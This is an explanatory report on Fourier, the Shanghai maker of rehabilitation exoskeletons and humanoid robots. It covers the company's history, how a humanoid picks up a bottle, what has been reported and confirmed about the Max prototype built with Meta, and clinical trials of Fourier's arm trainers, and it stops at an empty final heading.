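# Fourier, the Shanghai humanoid robot company that built the Max prototype with Meta

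## How a maker of rehabilitation machines became a humanoid robot company

Fourier (傅利叶, Fùlìyè) is a robotics company based in Shanghai. It makes machines that help patients relearn movements after a stroke or a spinal injury, and since 2023 it has also made humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. It drew wide attention on 1 November 2026, after the news site The Information reported that Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had built a humanoid prototype called Max with Fourier in about three months. Fourier responded only that any further news would come through official channels, according to *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* (Liu and Tao, 2026). Max drew on three earlier generations of Fourier's humanoids, according to 快科技's *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人 官方回应* (2026). Those humanoids grew out of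 a powered frame for people who could not walk.

### Founding and first machines

Gu Jie, who uses the name Alex Gu in English, was building robots as an undergraduate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, well before he had a company. In 2002, he and his team won the prize for the most creative design at China's first national robot innovation contest with a machine that shot basketballs. According to *让机器人成长为得力伙伴* (马, 2025), a profile in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, Zhou Bin was one of the friends who built robots with him in those years. Zhou was then at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a vice president of Fourier. After graduating, Gu joined National Instruments, an American maker of measuring equipment.

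Gu turned to medicine after the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, which killed about 70,000 people and left many others with spinal injuries. He saw foreign rehabilitation robots on television and thought of developing his own, according to *硬核技术传递柔软关怀* in the Chinese financial daily 证券时报. He told CompassList, in an interview for *Fourier Intelligence*, that few people in China had any notion of rehabilitation before the earthquake. He began working on rehabilitation robots in 2009 and founded Jinghe Robot in 2012 to make one called Flexbot. QJ Rehab, a maker of rehabilitation devices, bought Jinghe in 2015, and Gu started Fourier that July, according to CompassList's *Alex Gu (Gu Jie)*.

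Shanghai Daily's *Deadly earthquake inspires idea of robots as physical therapists* differs from other accounts in putting the founding in 2013 and describing Gu's earlier company as a maker of automated equipment for factories. July 2015 is the safer date because the Xinmin profile also gives it and Fourier's own timeline gives the same year. There is no dispute that the company was founded in Zhangjiang, a technology district in Pudong, in eastern Shanghai.

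Yang Zhihao, who joined in 2016 as the eleventh employee, told Ma that the team tested its first exoskeleton in a workshop of less than a hundred square metres. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a patient straps on, with joints that line up with the patient's own. Yang played the patient, and once the frame gripped him as soon as he put it on and tripped him. The frame was unsteady because its weight sat too high, and the hip motors often failed to lift a heavy patient out of a chair. The engineers fitted stronger motors and used paper and simple simulation software to work out the best angle for standing up and the order in which the joints should push.

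Fourier still had nothing to sell in May 2016, when China's industry ministry set out a national plan for robots, according to Song's *Robot devices give patients a chance to walk again*. Its first product, the Fourier X1 exoskeleton, came out in March 2017. Sensors in the joints and soles measured pressure so that the machine could adjust the patient's gait to the ground, according to China Daily's *Zhangjiang companies make a noise at World AI Conference* (2018). The company describes the X1 as the first leg exoskeleton sold commercially in mainland China.

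Fourier also sold the M2, a robot for arm rehabilitation. The patient grips a handle and steers a virtual hand that picks fruit on a screen. Sensors measure how hard the patient pushes, and motors add force if the push is too weak. In March 2018 Fourier shipped an M2 to the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix. China Daily's *Zhangjiang tech products become a hit overseas* (2018) called this the first export of a Chinese rehabilitation robot to the United States. Patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai began using Fourier's machines the same month.

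Price was a large part of the appeal. The second exoskeleton, the X2, came out in January 2019, weighed 18 kilograms and cost between 300,000 and 600,000 yuan. The Lokomat, a well-known Swiss machine for training the legs, cost more than 3 million yuan in China, though the two machines are not quite alike, so the comparison somewhat overstates the X2's price advantage. Gu told CompassList that Fourier kept its costs down by developing the expensive parts itself: the motion controller, the sensors and the speed reducer, a set of gears that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force. He said more than 500 hospitals and centres had Fourier's devices by late 2019.

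Fourier also sold the X2 to laboratories. In January 2019, Fourier, National Instruments and the University of Melbourne launched EXOPS, a platform that opened the X2's software and modular hardware to outside researchers. In 2020, Fourier introduced RehabHub, a set of connected machines for a whole rehabilitation department.

### From exoskeleton to humanoid

Fourier started its humanoid project in 2019, according to both the company and Lucia (2026) in *Why Meta Turned to China’s Fourier for Its Humanoid Robot*. A two-legged prototype followed in 2020, according to Fourier's account of its laboratory. In 2022 an early version stood and walked without a tether, and in July 2023 Fourier showed the GR-1 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. GR stands for "General Robotics".

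Fourier presents its move from rehabilitation machines to humanoids as one line of engineering, which is partly right. The unit that drives a joint in the exoskeleton, with motor, gears, sensor and controller in one housing, is also the core component of the GR-1, according to 马. Getting a heavy patient out of a chair and getting a robot onto its feet are similar problems for a hip motor. But a patient in an exoskeleton does many things that a humanoid has to do by itself. Yao Fang, a Paralympic fencing champion who walked in an X2 after two decades in a wheelchair, used forearm crutches, kept much of her own balance, looked where she was going and decided when to stop. Years of work on exoskeletons gave Fourier joints and experience with machines that touch people, but much less in vision, hands or unaided balance. For walking, it had to bring in other control methods, including reinforcement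 learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

Fourier began producing the GR-1 in December 2023. The company calls it the first mass-produced humanoid, though that depends on how many robots count as mass production. The GR-2 followed in 2024. Fourier released the N1, its first open-source humanoid, in April 2025 and the GR-3, a soft-covered robot for companionship and care, that August. It showed another model, the GR Nano, at the same Shanghai conference in July 2026.

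Fourier continued its medical work throughout. In June 2023 it launched Galileo, which combines a treadmill and moving platform with virtual reality. In 2026 it announced a version of its rehabilitation hub with a brain-computer interface, which reads a patient's intention to move from brain signals.

### Names, offices and the medical arm

The company is named after Joseph Fourier (1768–1830), the French mathematician who showed how to break a complicated signal into simple waves. Staff told the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and designs, that the name stands for finding the structure beneath human movement (WIPO, *Fourier*).

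Fourier's full legal name is 上海傅利叶智能科技股份有限公司, which its *Personal Information Processing Statement* (2025) translates as Shanghai Fourier Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd. The characters 股份, which mark a company limited by shares, were not in its original name. In English it traded as Fourier Intelligence until July 2024, when it split the brand into Fourier, for humanoids, and Fourier Rehab, for medical machines. The company's timeline lists the change under 2023, but this report follows The Robot Report's *Fourier Intelligence rebrands to Fourier and Fourier Rehab* (2024), which covered it as news that July.

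Some older articles, including TechNode Global's *Singapore’s Fourier Intelligence launches Advanced Rehab Robotics Center* (2023), call the company Singaporean. Fourier opened its first foreign office in Singapore in 2018 and ran much of its overseas medical business from there. Zen Koh, who had managed the Asia-Pacific operations of Hocoma, the Swiss maker of the Lokomat, was the public face of that business. Koh appears as "Co-founder and Group Deputy CEO" in a notice by Fourier Intelligence (2022) and as co-founder and global chief executive in a later conference biography from RehabWeek. The CEO Magazine's *Revolutionizing Rehab* says Koh established Fourier Intelligence in 2018. That cannot be true of the Shanghai company, which had already been selling exoskeletons for a year, but it would make sense if Koh set up the Singapore business then.

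Fourier Rehab's exact status is unclear. At the time of the split, The Robot Report described it as a specialised subsidiary under a Fourier group, but two months later the company's own brochure, Fourier's *RehabHub* (2024), called it "a division of Fourier". Unlike a division, a subsidiary is a separate legal company and can have outside shareholders. Neither source gives a shareholding, so Fourier Rehab's present ownership is also unclear.

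Fourier kept its medical business when it turned to humanoids. In May 2026 the Singaporean hospital group NHG Health signed an agreement with Fourier Rehab at Fourier's headquarters in Shanghai. A month later, when a Malaysian centre equipped by Fourier opened, Gu spoke for the overseas rehabilitation business and said it had grown by about 100% in a year (第一财经, *傅利叶拿下千万元级别订单*, 2026).

The figure usually given for Fourier's rehabilitation business, more than 2,000 institutions in over 40 countries, deserves some caution. Fourier gave it in July 2024 and was still giving it in November 2026, but its September 2024 brochure listed more than 1,000 installations in more than 30 countries. The units may differ, but the higher figure stayed the same through two years of reported rapid growth, so it is not a running count.

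### How a humanoid picks up a bottle

Suppose someone asks a humanoid to take a small bottle from a table. Cameras in its head send pictures to an onboard computer, and a sensor in each joint reports the joint's angle. A trained program, the *robot policy*, turns the pictures and angles into movements. It typically outputs a number for each joint many times a second, for example to move the shoulder slightly forward and straighten the elbow a little. As the arm moves, the pictures change, and the policy corrects the movement.

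Those numbers are set by training. Zhou Bin told 马 that the program can learn from existing records of experience, or the robot can go into real settings and learn by trial and error. Many of the records come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. An operator might guide the robot's hand to the bottle a few hundred times while the computer stores what the cameras saw and how the joints moved. Operators can also use teleoperation just to perform a task. If a person is steering the robot during a demonstration, a clean grasp is evidence of how well the joints and hand work, but not of how well the policy works.

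Gasgoo's *Fourier, GigaAI Forge Strategic Partnership* (2026) reported a July 2026 agreement under which Fourier supplies the robot and GigaAI, a software company, supplies its control policy, which the partners call an "operation brain".

Each number in the policy's list controls one *degree of freedom*, a single independent movement of a joint. An elbow that works as a hinge has one. A hip has three, because the leg can swing forward, swing sideways and twist. The GR-1 has 40 and the GR-2 has 53. More degrees of freedom let a robot reach around an obstacle in more ways, but they require more motors, which raise the robot's price, and the policy has to output more numbers correctly.

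An *actuator*, which combines a motor with gears, sensors and electronics, moves the joint. An electric motor on its own spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque, so the gears slow it down and multiply the torque. Torque is force times distance from the joint, measured in newton-metres. Holding a half-kilogram bottle at the end of a level arm 0.6 metres long takes 0.5 × 9.8 × 0.6, or about 3 newton-metres at the shoulder. If the arm weighs 4 kilograms, with its weight centred halfway along, it adds about 12 newton-metres. Most of a robot's strength goes into moving its own weight, so engineers care a lot about making actuators light.

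*Peak torque* is the most turning force a joint can exert for a short time. The GR-1's hip reaches 300 newton-metres, enough to hold up about 60 kilograms at the end of a level half-metre bar. A motor working that hard heats up quickly, so peak torque helps show whether a robot can stand up or catch a stumble but is a poor guide to how much it can carry for hours.

The arm now reaches the bottle, which stands a centimetre nearer than the policy had judged. A robot that controls only position would drive on to its target and knock the bottle over. *Force control* means controlling how hard the robot pushes as well as where it moves. One common method makes the joint behave like a spring:

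torque = stiffness × (wanted angle − actual angle)

The lower the stiffness, the more easily the arm gives way when it meets something. Fourier's hospital machines depend on the same ability to yield. Staff told Securities Times (证券时报) that the company's M4 leg exoskeleton provides most of the movement early in a patient's recovery, then gives less help and finally some resistance as the muscles regain strength.

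The last step is to grip the bottle. A *dexterous hand* has several separately driven fingers, and each of the GR-2's hands has 12 degrees of freedom. A two-jaw gripper could also lift the bottle, but holding it and unscrewing its cap with the same gripper would be difficult. The fingers have to close firmly enough to keep the bottle from slipping but gently enough not to crush it, so force control matters here too.

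### Products by date

| Date | Product |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Fourier X1 |
| By March 2018 | Fourier M2 (later ArmMotus) |
| January 2019 | Fourier X2 (later ExoMotus X2) |
| January 2019 | EXOPS |
| 2020 | RehabHub |
| June 2023 | Galileo |
| July 2023 | GR-1 |
| 2024 | GR-2 |
| April 2025 | N1 |
| August 2025 | GR-3 |
| By July 2026 | GR Nano |

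## What has been reported about Max, and who has confirmed it

Nearly everything known about Max comes from one article, *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, which the American subscription news site The Information published on 31 October 2026. The site relied on unnamed people familiar with the project. Outlets in China, Japan, Singapore and Hungary retold the story over the next few days, but their figures all come from the same sources. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report, in a brief carried by AsiaOne as *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026).

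### The robot

Max is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs about 48 kilograms. Its face is a screen that can mimic human expressions, and it has two speakers in its chest. Its five-fingered hands can pick up things like small bottles and toys, according to 快科技.

Meta and Fourier built Max in about three months. Meta's robotics team travelled to China for the work, and Li-Chen Miller, the vice president in charge of Meta's robotics products, stayed at Fourier's Shanghai factory for nearly two months. In late August, Meta showed Max to a group of employees at an internal robotics summit. If that demonstration came at the end of the three months, work began around the end of May and Miller was at the factory for more than half of it. Such a long stay by a vice president suggests that the two companies designed the robot together, since a customer ordering a finished machine would hardly need to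 send anyone for so long.

Max runs on Jetson Thor, a computer that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots. It runs large trained models inside the robot, so Max does not have to send camera images to a data centre and wait for an answer. A half-second delay is too long when a robot is losing its balance. Other robot makers can buy the same computer, so its use in Max does not show how well the robot works.

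Max also has separate software for controlling its movements, according to *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, a brief from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. The outlet did not report who wrote that software, which would help show how the companies divided the work. If Fourier wrote it, Fourier contributed a body that could already stand and move, and Meta could concentrate on the face, voice and hands. If Meta wrote it, Fourier was closer to a hardware supplier.

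Meta wanted Max to recognise voices from five metres away and interpret gestures from three, according to Lucia, who took the figures from The Information. These were targets, not test results. Max was also supposed to keep eye contact and to signal when it was listening or unsure. Signalling uncertainty would let a person repeat an instruction before the robot fetched the wrong thing.

The evidence on Max's hands is similarly limited. 快科技 reported what they can grasp, but not how often they succeed or whether a person was teleoperating them. Nothing in the coverage shows that Max can find a bottle in an untidy kitchen and pick it up without help.

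### What Max took from Fourier's earlier robots

Meta and Fourier spent the three months building on the hardware and experience behind Fourier's three previous generations of humanoids, which 快科技 lists as the GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3. They changed the body's proportions, the head's structure, the screen and the cameras, and added hands and shoe-like structures for the feet. Fourier had already fitted the GR-2 with dexterous hands, so "added" probably means that Max got a new pair.

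EconoTimes' *The Information Reports Meta Built a Humanoid Prototype With Fourier* (2026) compared the news with Fourier's product page, where the GR-3 is 165 centimetres tall and weighs 71 kilograms. Max is about 15 centimetres shorter and 23 kilograms lighter. Some of that difference is just size. Weight falls with the cube of height when a body shrinks evenly, so a GR-3 scaled down to 1.5 metres would weigh

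71 × (150 ÷ 165)³ ≈ 53 kilograms

Max is lighter still, by about 5 kilograms. Shortening a robot's legs also doesn't shrink its battery or computer. The published figures are rounded, but they fit the account of a redesigned body better than they fit a GR-3 with a new head.

EconoTimes, which published within hours of the story, also said The Information had given no details of the prototype's design or capabilities. The fuller accounts from 快科技, Lucia and others show that this was wrong. EconoTimes's warning that nobody had identified Max as a GR-3 was better supported.

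Three months is quick for adapting an existing humanoid, building it and getting it ready to show to staff, but it doesn't indicate how fast Fourier can develop one from scratch. Fourier started its humanoid project in 2019 and launched the GR-1 four years later.

### Max 2

The companies began work on a second prototype, Max 2, in September. It is to have a redesigned torso, hands that handle objects more precisely, a projector and extra sensors to help it use stairs. BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発 Museの「身体」として* (2026) adds that the companies plan some routine improvements, and lists the new robot's height, weight and computer as undisclosed.

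The list gives some idea of where the first Max fell short. Stairs are an obvious problem for a robot meant for houses, and the hands are being reworked after only a few months. The projector would let the robot show a recipe or a video on a wall, much as phones and some smart speakers do on their screens now, but it wouldn't add strength or dexterity. It makes sense if Meta thinks of the robot partly as a new place to use its assistant.

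### Has Meta confirmed the partnership?

News outlets disagree on whether Meta has confirmed the reports about Max. The Hungarian technology site PCWorld Plus reported in *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026) that Meta had confirmed them. A day later, 凤凰网 reported in *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026) that Meta had not yet publicly done so.

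The Hungarian site is right on the main point. According to 快科技 and BigGo ファイナンス, a Meta spokesperson told The Information that the work with Fourier was for internal research and experiments, and that Meta had no current plan to sell the prototypes. The spokesperson also said that Meta, like the rest of the industry, had to obtain components that are hard to get in the United States. By explaining the purpose of the work, Meta in effect acknowledged that it exists. 凤凰网 did not mention the reply, and its statement is true only in the sense that Meta had made no public announcement.

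But Meta confirmed much less than The Information reported. The accounts of its reply don't mention Max's size, the three months, Miller's stay in Shanghai or the plans for Max 2. The spokesperson may well have seen those details before publication and not disputed them, but that would be weaker than confirming them.

Fourier has neither confirmed nor denied the reports. On Monday 2 November it told the Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper for which Liu and Tao wrote their article, that it would release news through official channels. Gu Jie told the business news outlet Yicai the same day that it was "not convenient to reply" for now. Fourier gave The Paper, a Shanghai news site, the same answer it gave the Global Times, and its position was the same when Lucia wrote on 4 November. If the story were false, Fourier could easily have denied it. A confidentiality agreement with Meta would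 explain the silence, though neither company has mentioned one.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Meta is working with Fourier on humanoid prototypes | Unnamed sources and Meta's spokesperson |
| The work is for research, and Meta has no current plan to sell the prototypes | Meta's spokesperson |
| Some parts are hard to get in the United States | Meta's spokesperson |
| Max's size, weight, computer, face and hands | Unnamed sources |
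| The three-month build, Miller's stay in Shanghai and the August demonstration | Unnamed sources |
| Max 2 and its planned changes | Unnamed sources |
| Meta eventually wants a robot that consumers can buy | Unnamed sources, in line with an internal Meta memo from 2025 |
| Meta is hiring robot engineers in Shanghai and Shenzhen | Meta's public job advertisements |
| Fourier's own account of its part | None: Fourier and Gu Jie declined to give one |

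Meta's statement that it will not sell the prototypes does not rule out selling a later robot, since it was about these machines and the company's current plans. Companies rarely sell their first prototypes. People familiar with the project told The Information that the eventual aim is a finished consumer product, with no launch date, according to 钛媒体. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) likewise describes the prototypes as a step towards a future consumer robot. Whether Meta could sell a Shanghai-built robot in the United States depends partly on the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of radio equipment. The Information listed the commission among its article's topics.

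### What Meta wants from robots

Meta's interest in humanoids became public in February 2025, well before Max. The company planned to work on its own humanoid hardware, mainly for household chores, starting with folding clothes, serving water and loading a dishwasher. It also planned AI, sensors and software that many companies could use in their own robots, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push*. The technology site mashdigi compared this idea to Android, the operating system Google supplies to many phone makers.

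Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an internal memo that a new group would work on consumer humanoids within Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. The group would aim at "maximizing Llama's platform capabilities", according to EconoTimes, which cited Reuters. Llama was then Meta's main family of AI models. Bosworth later told the journalist Alex Heath that he had set up the research effort at the direction of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In *Humanoid robots are Meta’s next ‘AR-size bet’*, Heath reported that Bosworth put the effort on the scale of Meta's investment in augmented reality, the technology behind glasses that overlay images on the wearer's view. Heath took this to mean that Meta would spend billions of dollars.

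By 2026 the model had changed but the idea was much the same. Inside Meta, the humanoid was now the "physical embodiment" of Muse, the company's newer AI models and the assistant that runs on them. Muse can already answer questions and do things on a screen, and a robot would let it do household chores. BigGo ファイナンス credits this description to Zuckerberg and 钛媒体 credits it to Bosworth. Bosworth seems more likely, because he started the robot programme and The Information listed him, but not Zuckerberg, among the topics of its article.

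Meta has also been buying expertise in robot control software. On 1 May 2026 it completed its purchase, for an undisclosed price, of Assured Robot Intelligence, a startup developing AI models to help robots understand and predict what people do. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reports that the team, including co-founders Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, and was to work closely with Meta Robotics Studio. If the August demonstration marked the end of the three-month build, Meta completed the purchase about a month before work on Max began. A year earlier, Meta had released a model meant to help robots and other AI agents predict how the physical world will respond to their actions.

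Of the reported details, the hiring in China depends least on unnamed sources, because Meta advertised the jobs publicly. In September it sought a supplier development engineer for robotics in Shanghai. Such an engineer works with outside manufacturers until they can make a part reliably and in quantity, and 快科技 reported that the hire would help take robots from prototype to mass production. In October Meta advertised for a product design engineer in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, to work for Robotics Studio on everything from early designs to mass production. 快科技 also found an opening there for a technical project manager.

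The advertisements support the unnamed sources' claim that Meta eventually wants to make a product, since a company that only wanted a few research machines would have little need for an engineer to prepare suppliers for mass production. They are weaker evidence about Fourier, because neither 快科技 nor Liu and Tao reported that the advertisements named the company. Meta could use the same engineers to buy motors from other Chinese firms.

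### Why Meta might have chosen Fourier

Neither company has fully explained why Meta worked with Fourier. The only partial explanation from anyone involved is Meta's remark about parts. Access to parts is a reason to work in China, where a team can get motors, gears and sensors from nearby suppliers and replace a failed part quickly. But Meta could have bought Chinese parts and assembled them in California, and any humanoid maker in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hangzhou could offer access similar to Fourier's.

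Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, made a related argument about cost to the Global Times. Chen said that Meta was strong in AI but relatively weak at making hardware, while Fourier had proven experience of mass production and much lower costs than American companies. Chen added that because China makes most of the main components itself, a finished robot costs a fraction of a comparable American one. Chen gave no prices and had no inside knowledge of the deal, and began the argument with "If the reported partnership is accurate". Chen also used the case to argue that separating the Chinese and American technology industries is unrealistic, which is a reason for some caution, but the general point about Chinese costs is plausible. Like Meta's remark, it explains why Meta would choose a Chinese partner over an American one better than it explains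 why Meta would choose Fourier.

Fourier's existing robots are a better explanation for Meta's choice. Lucia suggests that Fourier brought an established hardware platform and engineers who could adapt it quickly. Lucia acknowledges that this is an inference, but it agrees with what the unnamed sources said about the three earlier generations and with the short building time. Mashdigi reported that Meta also had early talks with Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots, and with Figure AI, a Californian humanoid company. It is not known why Meta did not build Max with either of them.

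Fourier's history in hospitals might help explain Meta's choice. Lucia argues that years of rehabilitation work taught the company how people and machines interact, which suited Meta's wish for a robot that listens, reads gestures and holds eye contact. This is only partly convincing, because the force control in Fourier's exoskeletons would be useful in any robot that might bump into a child but doesn't help a robot recognise a voice from five metres away or make eye contact. The GR-3, which Fourier built around sight, hearing and touch, is much closer to what Meta wanted. If Fourier's experience with people did influence the choice, the GR-3 probably mattered more than the exoskeletons.

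Lucia also points to Nvidia. In 2024 Nvidia named Fourier among the humanoid developers working with Project GR00T, its programme to build a general-purpose AI model for humanoids. Experience with Nvidia's tools would have helped with a robot that runs on an Nvidia computer, but several other companies were in the same programme, so this was at most a small advantage.

The remaining explanation is about who supplies the AI. BigGo ファイナンス sees the project as a sign that Meta wants to concentrate on software and rely on outside partners for hardware. That would be easier with a partner that does not insist on using its own AI, and Fourier's agreement with GigaAI shows that it does not always insist. The arrangement with Meta looks similar, although nobody has reported who wrote the programs that Max runs or who owns the design. Unitree is taking a similar approach with the H2 Plus, a humanoid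 announced in June 2026 that other developers can use as a reference design with Nvidia's robot software.

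## What clinical studies show about Fourier's rehabilitation robots

Before it made humanoids, Fourier mainly sold leg exoskeletons and arm trainers with a handle that can guide, assist or resist a patient's hand. These machines are the basis for the idea that Fourier knows more than other humanoid makers about robots that work close to people.

The ArmMotus M2, the arm trainer that Fourier began exporting in 2018, moves its handle over a flat area, like a computer mouse on a desk. The later ArmMotus EMU moves in three dimensions and can support part of the weight of the patient's arm. It was probably developed from a research robot of the same name, which Fong, Crocher and others described at a conference in 2017.

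Of the exoskeletons, the ExoMotus M4 differs most from the X2. Its frame holds the patient upright, while X2 wearers balance with crutches. NR Times' *Rehab tech business wins further recognition for innovation* (2021) called it the only product of its kind with its own body-weight support. It is for people who have trouble walking after a stroke, a spinal injury or another disease of the central nervous system, according to iF Design's *ExoMotus M4 lower limb exoskeleton robot* (2022). Patients practise on a real floor, either level or gently sloping, so they feel the ground under their soles, according to the company's brochure, Fourier Intelligence's *ExoMotus™ M4* (2024). The therapist can set the stride length, the speed and how firmly the machine guides the legs, according to the product page, Fourier's *ExoMotus™ M4*.

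### How force control works in an arm trainer

Suppose a patient with a weak arm has to push the handle 30 centimetres away from the chest. Sensors measure the handle's position and how hard the hand is pushing. A computer compares that position with where the handle should be by then, and the motors add force if the hand has fallen behind. The computer repeats the comparison many times a second, so the help changes during the movement.

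A simple version is the spring rule for a robot's joint with a damper added, and with force and position in place of torque and angle:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × speed

Like the closer on a heavy door, the damper keeps the handle from jerking or overshooting. An example with round numbers, rather than Fourier's settings, might use a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a damping of 20 newtons for each metre per second. If the hand is 5 centimetres behind and moving at 5 centimetres a second, the spring gives 200 × 0.05 = 10 newtons and the damper takes away 20 × 0.05 = 1. The patient gets 9 newtons of help, roughly the weight of a bag of sugar. If the patient then pushes harder and closes the gap to 2 centimetres at the same speed, the help drops to 3 newtons.

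Too much help from a robot can make an exercise less useful, because the patient can relax and let the motors do the work. One solution is to delay the robot's help. The InMotion ARM, an American arm trainer, gives the patient two seconds to try alone first, according to *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation (tAVNS) Delivered During Upper Limb Interactive Robotic Training*.

Doctors at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, which had used Fourier's machines since 2018, chose another method when they tested the M2. Before each session in the assisted mode, the therapist set the help at 32 newtons, usually enough to finish the movement with no effort from the patient. After each success, the therapist reduced the help by 1 newton, until the patient could barely finish the movement. The M2 could not go below 15 newtons in this mode, so a patient who needed only 10 got too much help. Stronger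 patients worked against a resistance of up to 5 newtons. In the passive mode, the handle followed a set path whatever the patient did, but stopped if the patient applied more than 80 newtons to it.

### Two trials with stroke patients

Between April 2020 and January 2021, the Ruijin doctors recruited 53 people who had had a first stroke one to twelve months earlier. The doctors randomly assigned each patient to half an hour of either training on the M2 or arm exercises with an occupational therapist, five days a week for four weeks. Everyone also had about two and a half hours of other therapy a day. The main measure was the Fugl-Meyer score for the arm, in which an examiner rates 33 movements and reflexes from 0 to 2, for a total of up to 66. The examiners did not know which treatment each patient had received.

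Among the 48 patients who finished, those on the robot gained 7.9 points on average and those with a therapist gained 4.8. The doctors described this as recovering 65% faster, which is correct but makes the effect sound larger than it was. They took 5.25 points as the smallest gain that matters to a patient. Only the robot group's average passed that mark, but its advantage over the therapist group was only about 3 points. With the robot, 15 of 24 patients passed the mark, compared with 11 of 24 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

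The clearest gains were in the shoulder and elbow, the joints the M2 exercises. The doctors found no significant difference in the hand, which makes sense because the fingers mostly just hold the handle. They also found no significant difference in the Modified Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of everyday tasks such as dressing and eating. That result is more disappointing, because a higher Fugl-Meyer score is only useful if it helps patients with tasks like these.

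The robot's advantage was statistically significant only in patients at a middle stage of recovery, so the doctors also suggested that it helps most at that stage. This conclusion may be unreliable, because patients one stage further on had a slightly larger advantage, at 0.98 points a week against 0.81, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

*Effects of body weight-supported Tai Chi Yunshou training* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by the researchers who tested the EMU. They divided 93 patients at a Shanghai hospital into three equal groups. Every patient had an hour of treatment a day, five days a week for twelve weeks. One group spent the whole hour on ordinary therapy. The other two spent half of it on the EMU. One of these groups played games such as fishing and table tennis, while in the other the robot led the patient's arm through "cloud hands",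 a circling movement from Tai Chi. In the Tai Chi group, the robot carried 40% of the weight at first and none by the last two weeks.

Both robot groups ended with higher Fugl-Meyer scores than the ordinary therapy group, but the paper gives two different figures for how much the games group improved:

| Treatment | Score before | Score after 12 weeks | Gain worked out from the scores | Gain reported |
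|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary therapy | 25.1 | 40.7 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Therapy and robot games | 27.7 | 48.9 | 21.2 | 17.3 |
| Therapy and robot Tai Chi | 25.3 | 52.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

Half an hour of robot games raised scores by less than 2 points more than half an hour of extra therapy if the reported gain is right, but by more than 5 points more if the gain calculated from the scores is right, which is enough to pass the Ruijin doctors' mark. The results of a second arm test, the Wolf Motor Function Test, are also inconsistent. The two robot groups have almost equal average scores, but a separate comparison puts the Tai Chi group 4 points ahead, and in the accompanying text the games group is ahead.

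The Tai Chi result is more striking, but Fourier's robot does not fully explain it, because the games group used the same robot. If the difference between the groups is real, it came from the exercise. Enthusiasm for the Tai Chi programme may also have contributed. The examiners did not know which group each patient was in, but the patients and therapists did, and the researchers had designed the programme themselves and expected it to work better.

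Patients in this trial were on average about nine weeks past their stroke, when many people are still improving anyway. The ordinary therapy group gained almost 16 points without a robot, so before-and-after figures from a hospital or company are very weak evidence that a machine works unless there is a comparison group. Neither team followed its patients after treatment ended, so it isn't known whether the advantage lasted.

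None of the researchers in either trial listed Fourier as an employer. This is reassuring, but it does not show who paid for the machines.

*Synergy-based functional electrical stimulation and robotic-assisted for retraining reach-to-grasp in stroke*, the plan for a trial that combines a Fourier arm trainer with electrical stimulation of the muscles, claims that the Fourier system has been tested successfully on more than 500 stroke patients and that about 100 are in use worldwide. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the more than 1,000 installations in Fourier's 2024 brochure, even if the brochure's total includes other products. The passage reads more like a description of an older and better-studied machine, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's MIT-Manus, on which the InMotion ARM is based.

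### Larger trials of other makers' robots

The MIT-Manus has been tested much more rigorously than the robots in the Fourier trials. In *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, British researchers assigned 770 patients to the robot, to extra therapy of the same length or to usual care. After three months, 44% of the robot group had reached the trial's target for using the arm. This was not significantly better than either of the other groups, according to Lin, Li and colleagues (2022).

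Lin and colleagues ran their own trial with 172 patients at four Chinese centres, using an arm robot from another Shanghai company, Shanghai Electric GeniKIT. After three weeks, the robot group had gained 1.6 points more than patients who had the same amount of extra therapy, with a margin of error from slightly worse to 3.5 points better. They concluded that the robot was neither better nor worse for the arm than a therapist. One of the researchers worked for the robot's maker, although the team declared no conflicts of interest.

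Reviews that pool many trials report more favorable results for robots. Lin and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, which found improvements in arm function, strength and everyday activities. *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke*, an overview of such reviews, includes a 2022 review of 2,533 patients that found immediate benefits for control and use of the arm. Pooling helps when trials are small, but it doesn't correct weak designs, and the machines and the amount of training vary a lot between trials.

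The Ruijin doctors suggested that the robot in the British study might have done better if therapists had matched the training to each patient's stage of recovery. This is plausible, but their own trial could not test it because they matched the training in both groups.

The trials suggest that an hour on a Fourier arm trainer is probably about as good as an hour of similar exercise with a therapist, and possibly a little better for the shoulder and elbow. That could still help a hospital short of staff, but a therapist supervised every M2 session at Ruijin, so the trial did not show that the hospital could treat more patients with the same staff. The arm results also may not apply to the exoskeletons. Fourier's claim that the M4 reduces abnormal walking patterns early in recovery needs its own trials with people learning to walk.

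### How much of this helps with a humanoid

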